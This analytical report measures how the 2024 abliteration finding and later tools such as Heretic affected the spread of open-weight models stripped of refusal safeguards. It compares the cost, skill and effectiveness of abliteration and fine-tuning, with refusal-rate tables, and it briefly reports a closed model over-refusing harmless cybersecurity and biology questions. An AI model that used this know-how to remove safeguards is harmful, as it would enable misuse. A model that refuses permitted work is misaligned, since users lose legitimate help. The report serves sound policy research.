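Deletions cause the opposite error. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account with 936 repackaged copies disappeared from the platform. Repeating the search afterward would find 11% fewer copies and a ratio of 2.1. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads across the platform, also covers only models that were still public when its researchers collected the data. Older models have had more time to disappear, so a count made today probably understates how many existed in 2023 or 2024 and makes growth since then look steeper than it was. Saving a dated list of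 models every month would prevent this error in future counts. To correct the counts for earlier months, a researcher can check what share of the models on an old list is still public and scale up those counts accordingly.

A census can also badly miscount a single account. Alice (2026), which tests models for AI developers, counted 54 abliterated models from one producer and 187 compressed versions from one copier. For the same two accounts, 10a Labs counted 192 and 2,905, and Sokhansanj had found 1,593 for the copier in September 2025. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 15 for the copier. An account's public uploads can be listed in full, so checking a few large accounts by hand is a quick way to test a census.

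### What downloads measure

Researchers often count downloads because a stripped model does harm only if someone runs it. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Sokhansanj found 43.1 million, though the platform gave no figure for 9.7% of the repositories. Both totals cover several years, and the first is about four times the second.

The models at the top of Lin's list account for much of the difference. Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose pretrained model, is first, with almost 20 million downloads. Two of Mistral's own chat models are second and third, and four older pretrained models from the GPT-Neo and GPT-J families are also in the top ten. Nobody had stripped these seven models, but Lin and colleagues counted them because they judged them to lack safeguards. Together, the seven have 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the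 total.

The claim that single "uncensored" models have had up to 20 million downloads is therefore true only under this broad definition. The most downloaded abliterated model in Alice's report had 398,000, about a fiftieth as many, although the figures may cover different periods. To correct the total, a researcher has to check the most popular models by hand and remove every original release. This takes little time because only 8% of Lin's models had more than 10,000 downloads. That also means the average of 15,461 is far above what a typical model received.

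Sokhansanj's total needs less correction of this kind, and it is small by the platform's standards. One ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all 8,608 repositories combined.

Downloads are also very concentrated. Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads Sokhansanj tracked, and 20 accounts received 85.8%. The paper's abstract describes the five accounts as the "top 5%" of providers, which would be about 65 accounts, and 10a Labs repeats the 5% as a share of models instead of downloads. For measurement, the concentration mainly means that an error about one large account can distort the total.

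The share of downloads that go to compressed copies is less certain. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models make up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of tracked downloads, and concludes that people mostly want the full versions. But 10.1% of the 43.1 million tracked downloads is about 4.4 million, and the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest source of compressed copies had 9.2 million downloads alone. Sokhansanj left a third of the repositories out of the compression analysis because their labels were unclear, which may explain the gap. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the 10.1% figure is weak evidence that compressed copies are unimportant.

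The public can also see a model's downloads only for the past month or for its whole life, not for an earlier month such as June 2024. Lifetime totals favor older models, and past monthly totals are publicly available only if somebody saved them. Hugging Face does keep a history, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses monthly figures from November 2023 to July 2025 that the company supplied for leading developers such as Meta, Google and DeepSeek. The same figures for stripped models would show whether downloads rose after April 2024, but researchers would need to ask the company for them.

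Even a perfect download history would not show how many people downloaded these models. Sokhansanj points out that the platform publishes no per-user figures, and that someone who moves to a new computer or starts a fresh rented server may download the same model again. Enthusiasts also try many models. The 43.1 million downloads would represent about 4.3 million users at an average of ten downloads each, or 431,000 at an average of 100, and no published evidence favors either estimate.

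Download counts can also understate use, because one person can download a stripped model and let thousands of others use it through a website. Sokhansanj found this to be rare on OpenRouter, a large service that gives access to many companies' models. Only one of its 529 models was stripped in October 2025. Smaller services may be less selective. Some people also get their copies from other platforms. Lin and colleagues found a third of their models on at least one of five such platforms, whose downloads appear in neither total.

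A survey that asked a random sample of people whether they had run such a model in the past month would measure U directly. Without one, downloads are more useful for comparing two periods than for estimating the number of users. If the average user downloads about as many models now as in 2023, twice as many downloads means twice as many users, even if the number of downloads per user is unknown. But the average user may well download more now, because there are many more stripped models to try.

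## Dating the papers, tools and model releases

Comparing two periods requires a dividing date, and there are several possible ones for the 2024 research. The researchers announced their finding in April 2024 and published the full paper in June. A popular tutorial came out between the two, and a tool that automated the work followed in 2025. The table lists these events alongside the releases of some important source models and the first dated versions of those models with safeguards removed.

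| Date | Strand | Event | Distance from the forum post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Research | Papers on finding and using directions inside models | Up to 2 years before |
| Spring 2023 | Stripped models | Hobbyists share chat models fine-tuned to have no refusals | About 1 year before |
| 18 July 2023 | Source models | Meta releases Llama 2 | 9 months before |
| October 2023 | Research | Papers on removing safeguards by fine-tuning | 6 months before |
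| 18 April 2024 | Source models | Meta releases Llama 3 | 9 days before |
| 27 April 2024 | Research | Forum post with a demonstration notebook | – |
| 11 May 2024 | Stripped models | A second forum post applies the method to Llama 3 70B | 14 days after |
| 13 June 2024 | Tools and tutorials | Tutorial for hobbyists | 47 days after |
| 17 June 2024 | Research | Full paper | 51 days after |
| November 2025 | Tools and tutorials | Heretic, an automated tool | About 19 months after |
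| 16 June 2026 | Source models | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | Almost 26 months after |
| 27 July 2026 | Source models | Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | 27 months after |
| 28 August 2026 | Source models | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 28 months after |
| 31 August 2026 | Stripped models | A startup sells access to a stripped GLM-5.3 | 28 months after |

### Removal before April 2024

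Lin and colleagues' figures from April 2023 suggest that hobbyists were removing safeguards before academics wrote papers about it. Their early examples include versions of WizardLM and Llama 2 that were fine-tuned either on a chat dataset with the refusals deleted or on harmful examples.

The academic papers came about half a year later. Qi and colleagues published theirs on 5 October 2023, and *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* followed on 31 October. These papers therefore can't have started the practice of removing safeguards by fine-tuning. For abliteration, publication came before the practice.

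The technique behind abliteration also built on earlier work. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* cites work from 2022 onward that found the direction for a concept inside a model and used it to steer the model toward or away from that concept. In 2023 Belrose and colleagues erased such directions at every layer of a model, which is close to what abliteration does, but they did this for parts of speech and gender bias. Zou and colleagues found directions for harmfulness in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. Adding one of these directions raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points, but they reported no results on bypassing refusal.

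Rimsky and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they extracted a refusal direction and used it to change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. But steering did not get around the model's refusals when it wrote freely.

By the end of 2023, most parts of the method were public. Nobody had yet shown that erasing one direction would disable refusal in ordinary use, or had made the erasure a permanent edit. Rimsky later guided the project that led to the forum post, so the closest earlier work did not come from a rival team about to publish the same result. Nanda often meets people who wrongly believe that the post introduced steering, and a chronology that began in April 2024 would encourage the same mistake.

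### From a forum post to a single command

The forum post of 27 April came with a notebook (a web page of code that readers could run) by Andy Arditi. Commenters discussed which parts of the work were new, and on 28 April the authors added a section on earlier research. On 2 May a post about SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, linked to the finding, so the finding had reached people who follow AI policy within five days. On 11 May another forum post described applying the method to an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks, not just answer questions) built on Llama 3 70B.

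Labonne (2024) introduced the method to hobbyists in *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* on 13 June, almost seven weeks after the forum post, which the tutorial cites as a source. The full paper came out four days after the tutorial, so neither the tutorial nor the May adaptation could have relied on it. The forum post was therefore enough to start hobbyist use, though the paper may later have affected the method's standing among researchers.

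The next big step, a tool called Heretic that removes a model's safeguards automatically, took much longer. It appeared in November 2025, about 19 months after the forum post and 17 months after the tutorial. 10a Labs date the tool only to late 2025, but their upload records list no models made with Heretic in October and 132 in November.

According to 10a Labs, removing safeguards used to require working knowledge of a model's internals and the ability to follow a programming workflow, but Heretic reduced the job to one typed command. *Heretic and the new reality of modifiable AI safety* (2026) similarly describes a shift from manual experiments checked with improvised tests, which suited a "researcher with time", to an automated tool that suits a "user with a capable workstation".

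Both descriptions probably overstate how hard removal was in the months just before Heretic. People can often run a tutorial's code without understanding it, at least on a model like the one in the tutorial. Expertise would have mattered more when a model was built differently or the first attempt failed. If so, the skill required fell twice, first for a few popular models in mid-2024 and then for most others in late 2025. One producer in 10a Labs' data used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days, which would be hard to do by hand.

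Heretic automated a method that had been public since April 2024 and doesn't seem to have needed a new scientific discovery. The 19 months before its release may mostly reflect how long it took for somebody to decide to build it. Another developer might have built it in the autumn of 2024, or nobody might have. Heretic therefore poses the same attribution problem as the earlier libraries and tutorials, since it depended on the 2024 finding but came out long afterward.

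People who pay for access to a model without safeguards don't need the skill to remove them. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto startup that removed the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and launched the result on a Monday. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese report of Thursday 3 September, places the launch in the same week, so the date was 31 August. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) explains that the company runs the model itself and doesn't offer the altered weights for download. Lin and colleagues had already found websites that charged for access to models without safeguards, but this company offers a very large and recent model that few of its customers could run at home.

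### Which date counts as publication

The natural date for studying a decision about disclosure is 27 April 2024, when the finding, the method and the demonstration became public together. A study of whether tutorials matter should start from 13 June, and a study of full automation should start from November 2025. Each date also has its own counterfactual. For example, the researchers could have announced the finding in April without the notebook, but a study that treats the whole post as one event can't show what difference that would have made.

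The choice of date can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose that hobbyists made 100 stripped models a month until 27 April and 150 a month from then on, and that the research caused the whole increase. An analyst who uses 27 April finds the full rise of 50 a month. If the analyst instead uses the date of the full paper, with the previous three months as a baseline, 51 of the 92 baseline days are already at the higher rate. This raises the baseline to about 128 a month and reduces the apparent rise to about 22.

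Choosing too early a date also shrinks the estimate. If the analyst uses the year following the paper of 31 October 2023, almost six months at the old rate count as "after". The average for that year is about 126 a month, so the apparent rise is 26 a month.

Dating a paper too late also distorts release lags. If 17 June were treated as the publication date, the Llama 3 adaptation of 11 May would count as evidence of how quickly people removed safeguards before publication, even though it used a method that was already public.

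### How soon a stripped version appears

The release lag has to start on the day the weights become public, because outsiders can't edit them before then. In 2026, that can be well after the announcement. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model had become better at finding security flaws than Z.ai had planned, and the company wanted to strengthen its protections first. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were out.

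Accounts differ on when Z.ai released the weights. Cornelißen, writing on 29 August, dates the release to 28 August and adds that the promised date had already passed. noze's *GLM-5.3* dates it to 25 August, three days before the deadline. The later date seems more likely, because Cornelißen was writing the day after it and because *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) repeats Z.ai's own account of a two-week wait. That would mean the startup's version came three days after the weights, or six if noze is right. The lag from the announcement would be 17 days.

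The startup may not have been first, since Vonk reports that modified versions were online within days of release. Its version may also not meet a strict definition of "working". The company told Gizmodo that its models still won't write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and the claim that the original model's abilities carried over unchanged comes from the company itself.

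Anthropic provided better evidence that GLM-5.3's safeguards could be removed, by removing them as a test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 29 September, 32 days after the model's release. According to Vonk's summary, the altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% before. An analyst who accepts only published test results would therefore put the upper limit at 32 days instead of three.

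| Source model | Weights public | Earliest dated stripped version | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 18 July 2023 | Fine-tuned by researchers, published 31 October 2023 | At most 105 days |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | Refusal direction erased, described 11 May 2024 | At most 23 days |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | None with a date | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | None with a date | Unknown |
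| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | Startup's version, launched 31 August 2026 | At most 3 days |

The fall from 105 days to three is not evidence that the 2024 research shortened the lag, because all three figures are upper limits and the first two depend on when researchers wrote up their work. A team may finish an experiment weeks before publishing it, and a hobbyist may have removed the same model's safeguards long before that. Qi and colleagues had removed the safeguards from a smaller Llama 2 chat model by 5 October 2023, which reduces the limit for the Llama 2 family to 79 days. An early upload by a hobbyist could reduce it to a week.

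The GLM-5.3 figure, by contrast, comes from a company founded in 2025 to sell this kind of model, which had every reason to be ready on release day. It also had access to suitable hardware. Cornelißen says the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run, far more than an ordinary computer has. The short lag shows how fast a prepared business can work in 2026, but it is little evidence of what hobbyists would have managed with fine-tuning.

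The sample consists of five models, chosen because somebody recorded dates for them. Only one came out well before April 2024, and none is obscure, although a cheaper method should shorten the lag most for obscure models. Two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, have no figure. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its evaluation of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, but this doesn't establish when a stripped version appeared. Size alone is unlikely to have protected Kimi K3, since researchers had already removed safeguards from its trillion-parameter predecessor, Kimi K2. A missing date could mean that nobody has stripped the model, or that somebody did so without attracting attention. Leaving such models out would make the average lag too short, because fast removals of famous models are the ones that journalists report.

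Upload dates on Hugging Face could provide a much better sample. A researcher could list every chat model that the main developers released in the year before and the year after April 2024, find the earliest version of each that someone had stripped by any method, and test whether it complies. Models with no stripped version would stay in the sample, with a lag recorded as longer than the time observed. Deleted uploads would distort this sample, as they distort the counts. If the first stripped version of a 2023 model was deleted, the earliest surviving one gives a lag that is too long, so the lag could seem to fall after 2024 even if it never changed.

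### Events that overlap with publication

The most problematic coincidence is the release of Llama 3, nine days before the forum post. People make all kinds of modified versions of a popular new model, so the number of models with their safeguards removed would probably have risen in May 2024 even without research on refusal. Both events often influenced the same models, since hobbyists now had an easier method and a new model they wanted to use it on. The adaptation of 11 May used Llama 3, and Labonne's tutorial begins by describing the Llama 3 chat models as "heavily censored".

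Anyone who uploaded a stripped Llama 3 in the nine days from 18 to 26 April did so without the forum post. A working version from those days would directly show that the release lag can be short without publication, and would make it hard to argue that the research sped up access to Llama 3 at all. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the research sped up access, since nine days is not long to prepare a fine-tuned model. Stripped versions of older models such as Llama 2 offer another check, because the release of Llama 3 gave nobody a new reason to make them.

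10a Labs' data cover less than four months before the forum post, which is too short to show whether production was already rising. Lin's monthly figures are more useful for this because they start a year before the post, although they use a broader definition.

The supply of source models also changed in the year after the forum post. In the first quarter of 2024, Chinese models were the basis of 1% of the new repositories that 10a Labs identified. By the second quarter of 2025 the share was 55%, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. 10a Labs attributes the shift to Qwen's wide use, not to a particular preference for Chinese models. When more good open models are available, hobbyists have more models to remove safeguards from, whichever method they use.

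New applications built on models stripped of their safeguards began to multiply in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed, so Heretic can't have started this growth, though it may have added to it later. 10a Labs connect the growth to Ollama, software that makes it easy to run models on one's own computer.

The startup launched in August 2026 with a method that came from the 2024 research, but some of the demand for its product seems to have come from the behaviour of Fable 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained about the model's refusals of harmless questions on cybersecurity and biology, and the startup appears to be aiming at those customers.

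## Comparing the cost of removal before and after the discovery

The two prices given earlier for a 70-billion-parameter model, under $200 for fine-tuning and under $5 for abliteration, cover different things, so the difference of about $195 may not be the actual saving. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported the fine-tuning price in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, for a model that then refused about 1% of harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues reported the abliteration price.

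### What the prices include

The $200 budget covered generating training examples and renting a graphics processor (GPU) for Mixtral and three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. The $5 covers only computing.

Fine-tuning also became cheaper between the two papers. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) removed the safeguards from Llama 3 70B by fine-tuning it on examples from earlier projects, for less than $2.50. The paper came out in July 2024, two weeks after the full paper on the refusal direction.

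| | Fine-tuning, 2023 (Lermen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning, 2024 (Volkov) | Abliteration, 2024 (Arditi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under $200, including making the examples | Under $2.50, computing only | Under $5, computing only |
| GPUs | One | One | Four |
| Machine time for a model of about 70 billion parameters | Not reported | 45 minutes | About an hour |
| Harmful answers to train on | Yes, newly generated | Yes, about 5,000 to 18,000 existing examples | None |

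Abliteration saved little or no money on computing in mid-2024. The prices are all upper limits, so they can't show which method was cheaper. Volkov expected abliteration to need less computing than fine-tuning, and the differences in the table may partly reflect the teams' different machines. Whichever method was cheaper, both cost too little to have stopped anyone.

The cost of fine-tuning fell for reasons largely unrelated to research on refusal. Volkov estimates that removing safeguards from a model of a given ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, mostly because of general improvements in training software. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from another project, but the trend is clear enough to matter for C₀, the cost without publication. Using the 2023 cost as C₀ for the summer of 2024 would credit interpretability research with savings that came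 from other sources.

The difference in cost also depends on the number of models, because the same training examples can be reused. Suppose the examples cost $150 to make and each training run costs $2.50. Fine-tuning one model then costs $152.50, compared with $5 for abliteration, but fine-tuning 50 models costs $275, compared with $250. Abliteration could therefore save almost no money for the prolific uploaders who make a large share of stripped models, if one set of examples works on all the models.

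The comparison is similar for computing time. On Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned for about ten minutes, while finding a refusal direction in a model of that size took about five. Yet according to Volkov, a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with its safeguards removed took 20 days to appear publicly. Computing time can explain very little of that wait. Somebody had to decide to do the work, learn how to do it and check the result, so a method that saves people time could shorten the release lag far more than one that saves computing time.

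### The missing need for harmful examples

Arditi and colleagues found the training run easy. It was harder to build a set of harmful requests paired with good harmful answers, which they say "requires non-trivial effort". They generated several answers to each request with another model, discarded the unsuitable ones, and ended up with 243 pairs. Abliteration needs harmful requests, which researchers had already published as test sets, but it doesn't need harmful answers.

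The need to assemble harmful answers may have mattered more than the money. A hobbyist can rent a GPU in a few minutes, but assembling the answers takes judgment and a willingness to read unpleasant material. A model that learns from short or badly written answers may also start to write like them, so someone who wants a pleasant general-purpose assistant has to worry about the quality of these answers, even though they have nothing to do with most of its uses.

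Because removal used to require examples of harmful answers, researchers could also withhold them. Lermen and colleagues published their results but not the dataset or the exact methods, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work still had to do much of it themselves. Abliteration doesn't require harmful answers, so there are none to withhold, and a description of the finding reveals most of the method.

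How much effort the discovery saved depends on which kind of fine-tuning people would otherwise have used. Hobbyists in 2023 had already made models stripped of safeguards by training on ordinary chat data with the refusals deleted, which requires no harmful answers. The discovery saved them the work of filtering the data and running the training.

Later research has further reduced the data requirements for removing safeguards by fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples badly damaged the safeguards of three models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest then refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests. Lermen and colleagues achieved a much more complete removal with a larger dataset, reducing refusals to 1%, although the tests differ. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes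 a method that uses no harmful examples. However, it has to update every parameter, because a form of training that takes less computation failed to change refusal in some models. The discovery therefore probably saved the most data in 2024 and has saved less since.

The skill each method required is harder to compare. In 2024 fine-tuning was a standard industrial technique with mature software, and Volkov concluded that using it to remove safeguards took few specialist resources. Abliterating an unfamiliar model could require some knowledge of its internals. Abliteration may at first have been harder to learn for someone who already fine-tuned models, and this changed permanently only with Heretic.

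### How well the 2024 method worked

A cheaper method is only a saving if it works about as well as the earlier one. Arditi and colleagues tested their edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and used a separate program to judge whether each answer did what the request asked. The attack success rate is the share of answers that did.

| Model after abliteration | With its default system prompt | Without a system prompt |
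|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the software puts before the user's message. Llama-2's default prompt includes an instruction to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. This difference in wording doesn't fully explain the gap, because giving Qwen 7B and 14B the Llama-2 prompt lowered their rates only to 75.5% and 78.0%. Llama-2 seems to follow system prompts more closely in general. Across 12 system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B averaged 30.0% but varied widely, while Qwen 7B averaged 76.7% and varied little.

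The right-hand column is more relevant for estimating misuse, since anyone who runs a model at home can leave out the system prompt. But the left-hand column shows that the edit did not destroy Llama-2's ability to refuse, since a system prompt telling the model to be safe restored much of its refusals.

Even the figures in the right-hand column look low compared with fine-tuning, but the two methods were measured differently. Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Llama-2 70B refused only 5 of 520 harmful requests, while the abliterated version succeeded on 62.9%. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, mainly by searching for stock phrases.

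Two direct comparisons on Llama 3 are fairer. Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version and found that it refused 0% of harmful requests, against 1% after abliteration. A safety classifier judged 8% of the fine-tuned model's answers harmless and 15% of the abliterated model's. Volkov tested both methods on HarmBench, using abliterated weights supplied by Arditi's team. Averaged over six categories of harm, excluding copyright, both methods scored 93% on the 8-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning scored 96% and abliteration 92%. Fine-tuning was therefore slightly more thorough, but few users would notice the difference.

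Abliteration may have done less damage to other abilities than fine-tuning. Volkov's fine-tuned models lost 8.3 and 4.6 percentage points on a short mathematics test, while the abliterated 8-billion-parameter model lost 4.5 and the larger one gained 0.9. Short tests like this are noisy. When Arditi and colleagues gave an abliterated Llama 3 8B the full version, it lost only 1.6 points, so an error of about three points is plausible. Lermen and colleagues found no loss from fine-tuning on two general tests, and their 70-billion-parameter model scored a point higher than the original on each.

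Arditi and colleagues' 13 models lost an average of less than one percentage point on most tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Every model's score on it fell, by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Earlier work had found the same drop after fine-tuning, so the cause may be the loss of the safeguards rather than either removal method. Some of the questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, and a cautious model tends to answer these correctly. When asked why the government hides the truth about alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the abliterated version offered reasons for a cover-up.

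### What tests in 2026 found

Both the models and the methods have changed since then. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) used Heretic with several methods to remove the safeguards from five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release. Below is the share of 972 harmful requests that each model still refused, with the older release first.

| Models | Before editing | After an edit in the 2024 style | After the best method tested |
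|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | 47.4%, 74.3% | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | 73.8%, 90.1% | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | 33.5%, 68.3% | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | 32.8%, 28.5% | 3.7%, 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | 20.6%, 54.6% | 4.7%, 18.0% |

The plain 2024 edit left four of the five newer models refusing more than half of the requests, and on Gemma-4-31B it failed altogether. Later methods did far better, though none was best on every model. This makes the original finding's effect harder to measure, because a hobbyist who strips a 2026 model cheaply and well also benefits from two years of other people's improvements. Those improvements build on the finding, but the cost and quality that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 no longer describe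 what their method would achieve on newer models.

A determined person could also get lower refusal rates than those in the table. Young allowed the software 100 attempts per model and accepted only edits that changed the model's behaviour very little. Uploaders who worked without those limits did better. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, and the average ability of each changed by less than one percentage point. The results also depend partly on chance. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models, the refusal rate typically moved by 9 points and once by 25, so running the tool twice and keeping the better result can lower the refusal rate with very little effort.

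A low refusal rate overstates how useful a model is to someone with harmful aims. A second classifier classified only about 75% of the non-refusals as harmful. If that average held for the version of Qwen3.8-27B that refused 14% of requests, the model would have given harmful answers to about 65% of all requests.

The damage to general ability was mostly small, with average changes ranging from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9 across 42 edited models. But a more aggressive version of one edit, which lowered Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate by a further 20 points, also lowered its average ability by 21 points, including a drop of 53 points on a programming test. Judged by refusal rate alone, that version would have looked like an improvement.

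Standard tests can also miss changes in behaviour. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked two models and their abliterated versions to predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task that none of them refused. Over 21,600 predictions, abliteration made the Gemma model 12.2 percentage points more likely to predict a rise and the Qwen model 7.4 points more likely. It also made Gemma slightly less confident and Qwen more confident. None of the versions could predict the market, so these changes did not reflect better forecasting. Both abliterated models came from the same uploader, and other people's versions might behave differently.

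Fafuła also had to discard a whole run because one downloaded model with its safeguards removed came with an outdated file for formatting messages, which garbled the instructions. Most users would never notice this fault and would attribute its effect on the answers to the removal of safeguards.

Neither study included a fine-tuned model for comparison. They show that abliteration in 2026 can be thorough and fairly clean, but not that it gives better results than fine-tuning would now.

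### What popularity proves

That comparison was already in dispute in 2024. In the comments on the original forum post, one person doubted that people who wanted to remove refusals by whatever worked best, and who carefully optimised their fine-tuning, would choose this method. Someone replied that people had chosen it in practice.

The evidence on effectiveness supports the sceptic. Fine-tuning matched or slightly beat abliteration in both comparisons on Llama 3, and Arditi and colleagues used a single, fairly basic training setup, so careful tuning could only have widened the gap. But the reply is about the effort hobbyists put into the whole job, including the hours spent on data. A slightly less thorough method can be the better choice for them if it takes much less work.

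The reply also came early. Fine-tuned originals still outnumbered abliterated ones in July 2025, and abliterated ones became more numerous only after Heretic appeared. People may therefore have chosen Heretic more for its convenience than for its method, and a one-command fine-tuning tool might have been just as popular.

Popularity is also a poor guide to how much time a method saves. If one route to work takes 50 minutes and another takes 55, nearly everyone may take the first, even though it saves them only five minutes. Thousands of abliterated models show that many people found abliteration good enough and preferred it to the alternatives they knew about. They don't show whether fine-tuning would have taken those people another hour or another month, or whether they would have given up.

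### Very large models and coding agents

The largest models that Young tested have about 32 billion parameters, while the largest open models of 2026 have more than a trillion. At that size, memory is the main expense. Lermen and colleagues put the GPU memory needed to fine-tune a compressed 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 80 gigabytes, or at least 35 with stronger compression. At the same ratio, a trillion parameters would take about 500 to 1,100 gigabytes. Abliteration also requires loading the model, so its advantage over this low-memory fine-tuning should be modest.

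The advantage could be much larger for a model that resists low-cost fine-tuning. Volkov cites more than 780 gigabytes of memory for training every parameter of a 65-billion-parameter model. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 12,000 gigabytes, which is beyond almost any hobbyist and many companies. This case is realistic, since *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* found that some models do resist low-cost fine-tuning. But abliteration also gets more expensive as models grow. An automated search that edits and tests a model 100 times costs very little on a small model but a lot on a very large one.

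The difference may hardly matter to an organisation that can already afford to run such a model. A business that sells access to a stripped model pays for hardware every day, so the cost of one removal soon becomes a small share of its spending. The saving matters more to people who would rent the hardware for a few hours, produce a stripped file and share it.

AI coding agents are reducing the difference in skill that fine-tuning and abliteration require. An agent can set up a training run, write the surrounding code and fix the errors, which is the part of fine-tuning that used to deter beginners. It can also filter or generate data, though agents from the large companies may decline to produce harmful examples. Agents make less difference to abliteration because Heretic had already reduced it to one command. A beginner in 2026 may therefore find the two methods about equally easy, whereas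 in 2024 fine-tuning would have been much more work. Nobody seems to have tested this by timing beginners on both, so an estimate of ΔC for 2026 has to assume how much of the old difference is left.

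## Estimating what would have happened without publication

We can't observe what 2024 would have been like without the forum post, so any estimate of X₀ must rely on indirect evidence. An analyst can extend the trend from before the post, compare stripped models with something the research should have affected less, or assess how close others were to the same result. None of the three studies that count stripped models goes beyond a before-and-after comparison, so the estimates below are rough calculations from their published totals.

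### Extending the earlier trend

An interrupted time series fits a line to the months before an event, extends the line past the event and compares it with what happened. New stripped models have tended to grow by a percentage and not by a fixed number, so it makes sense to fit the line to logarithms:

log Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of new stripped models in month t, T is the month of the event, and Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. β₀ and β₁ describe the trend before T, β₂ is any sudden jump at T, β₃ is any change in the growth rate afterward, and εₜ is random variation. A β₂ of 0.18, for example, means a jump of about 20%. Dropping the two terms that contain Dₜ leaves the counterfactual, exp(β₀ + β₁t).

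The design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at T. The second assumption fails for April 2024, because Llama 3 came out nine days before the forum post. An analyst could add a term for new source models, but monthly counts can't separate the effects of a big release and a forum post in the same month.

The series by Lin and colleagues suits this design best. It rises from 42 new models in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, an average growth of about 14% a month. Constant growth at that rate would give about 204 new models in April 2024.

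The figure of 204 comes from a curve drawn through March 2025, so it already includes any effect of the post and can't serve as the counterfactual. A counterfactual would use only the months up to April 2024. Lin and colleagues give figures for the first and last months and plot the rest, and they mention no change of pace in April 2024 when describing the series. The table shows how much the result depends on the April count.

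| New models in April 2024, if they numbered | Monthly growth up to then | Trend's prediction for March 2025 | Actual 872 minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 9.9% | 366 | +506 |
| 204 | 14.1% | 872 | 0 |
| 300 | 17.8% | 1,819 | −947 |

If the April 2024 count were 130 models, the post would seem to account for more than half of the output a year later. If the count were 300, the post would seem to have prevented 947 models a month, which is absurd. It would be more likely in that case that early growth was too fast to last.

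There is good reason to doubt that growth continues at a constant percentage rate. If the 14% rate had continued for another 11 months, there would have been about 3,700 new models in February 2026. 10a Labs found between 879 and 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026, including copies, even though Heretic was in wide use. Their definition is narrower than Lin's, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. A straight line between Lin's two end points fits them just as well as the curve, and it gives 475 models for April 2024 instead of 204.

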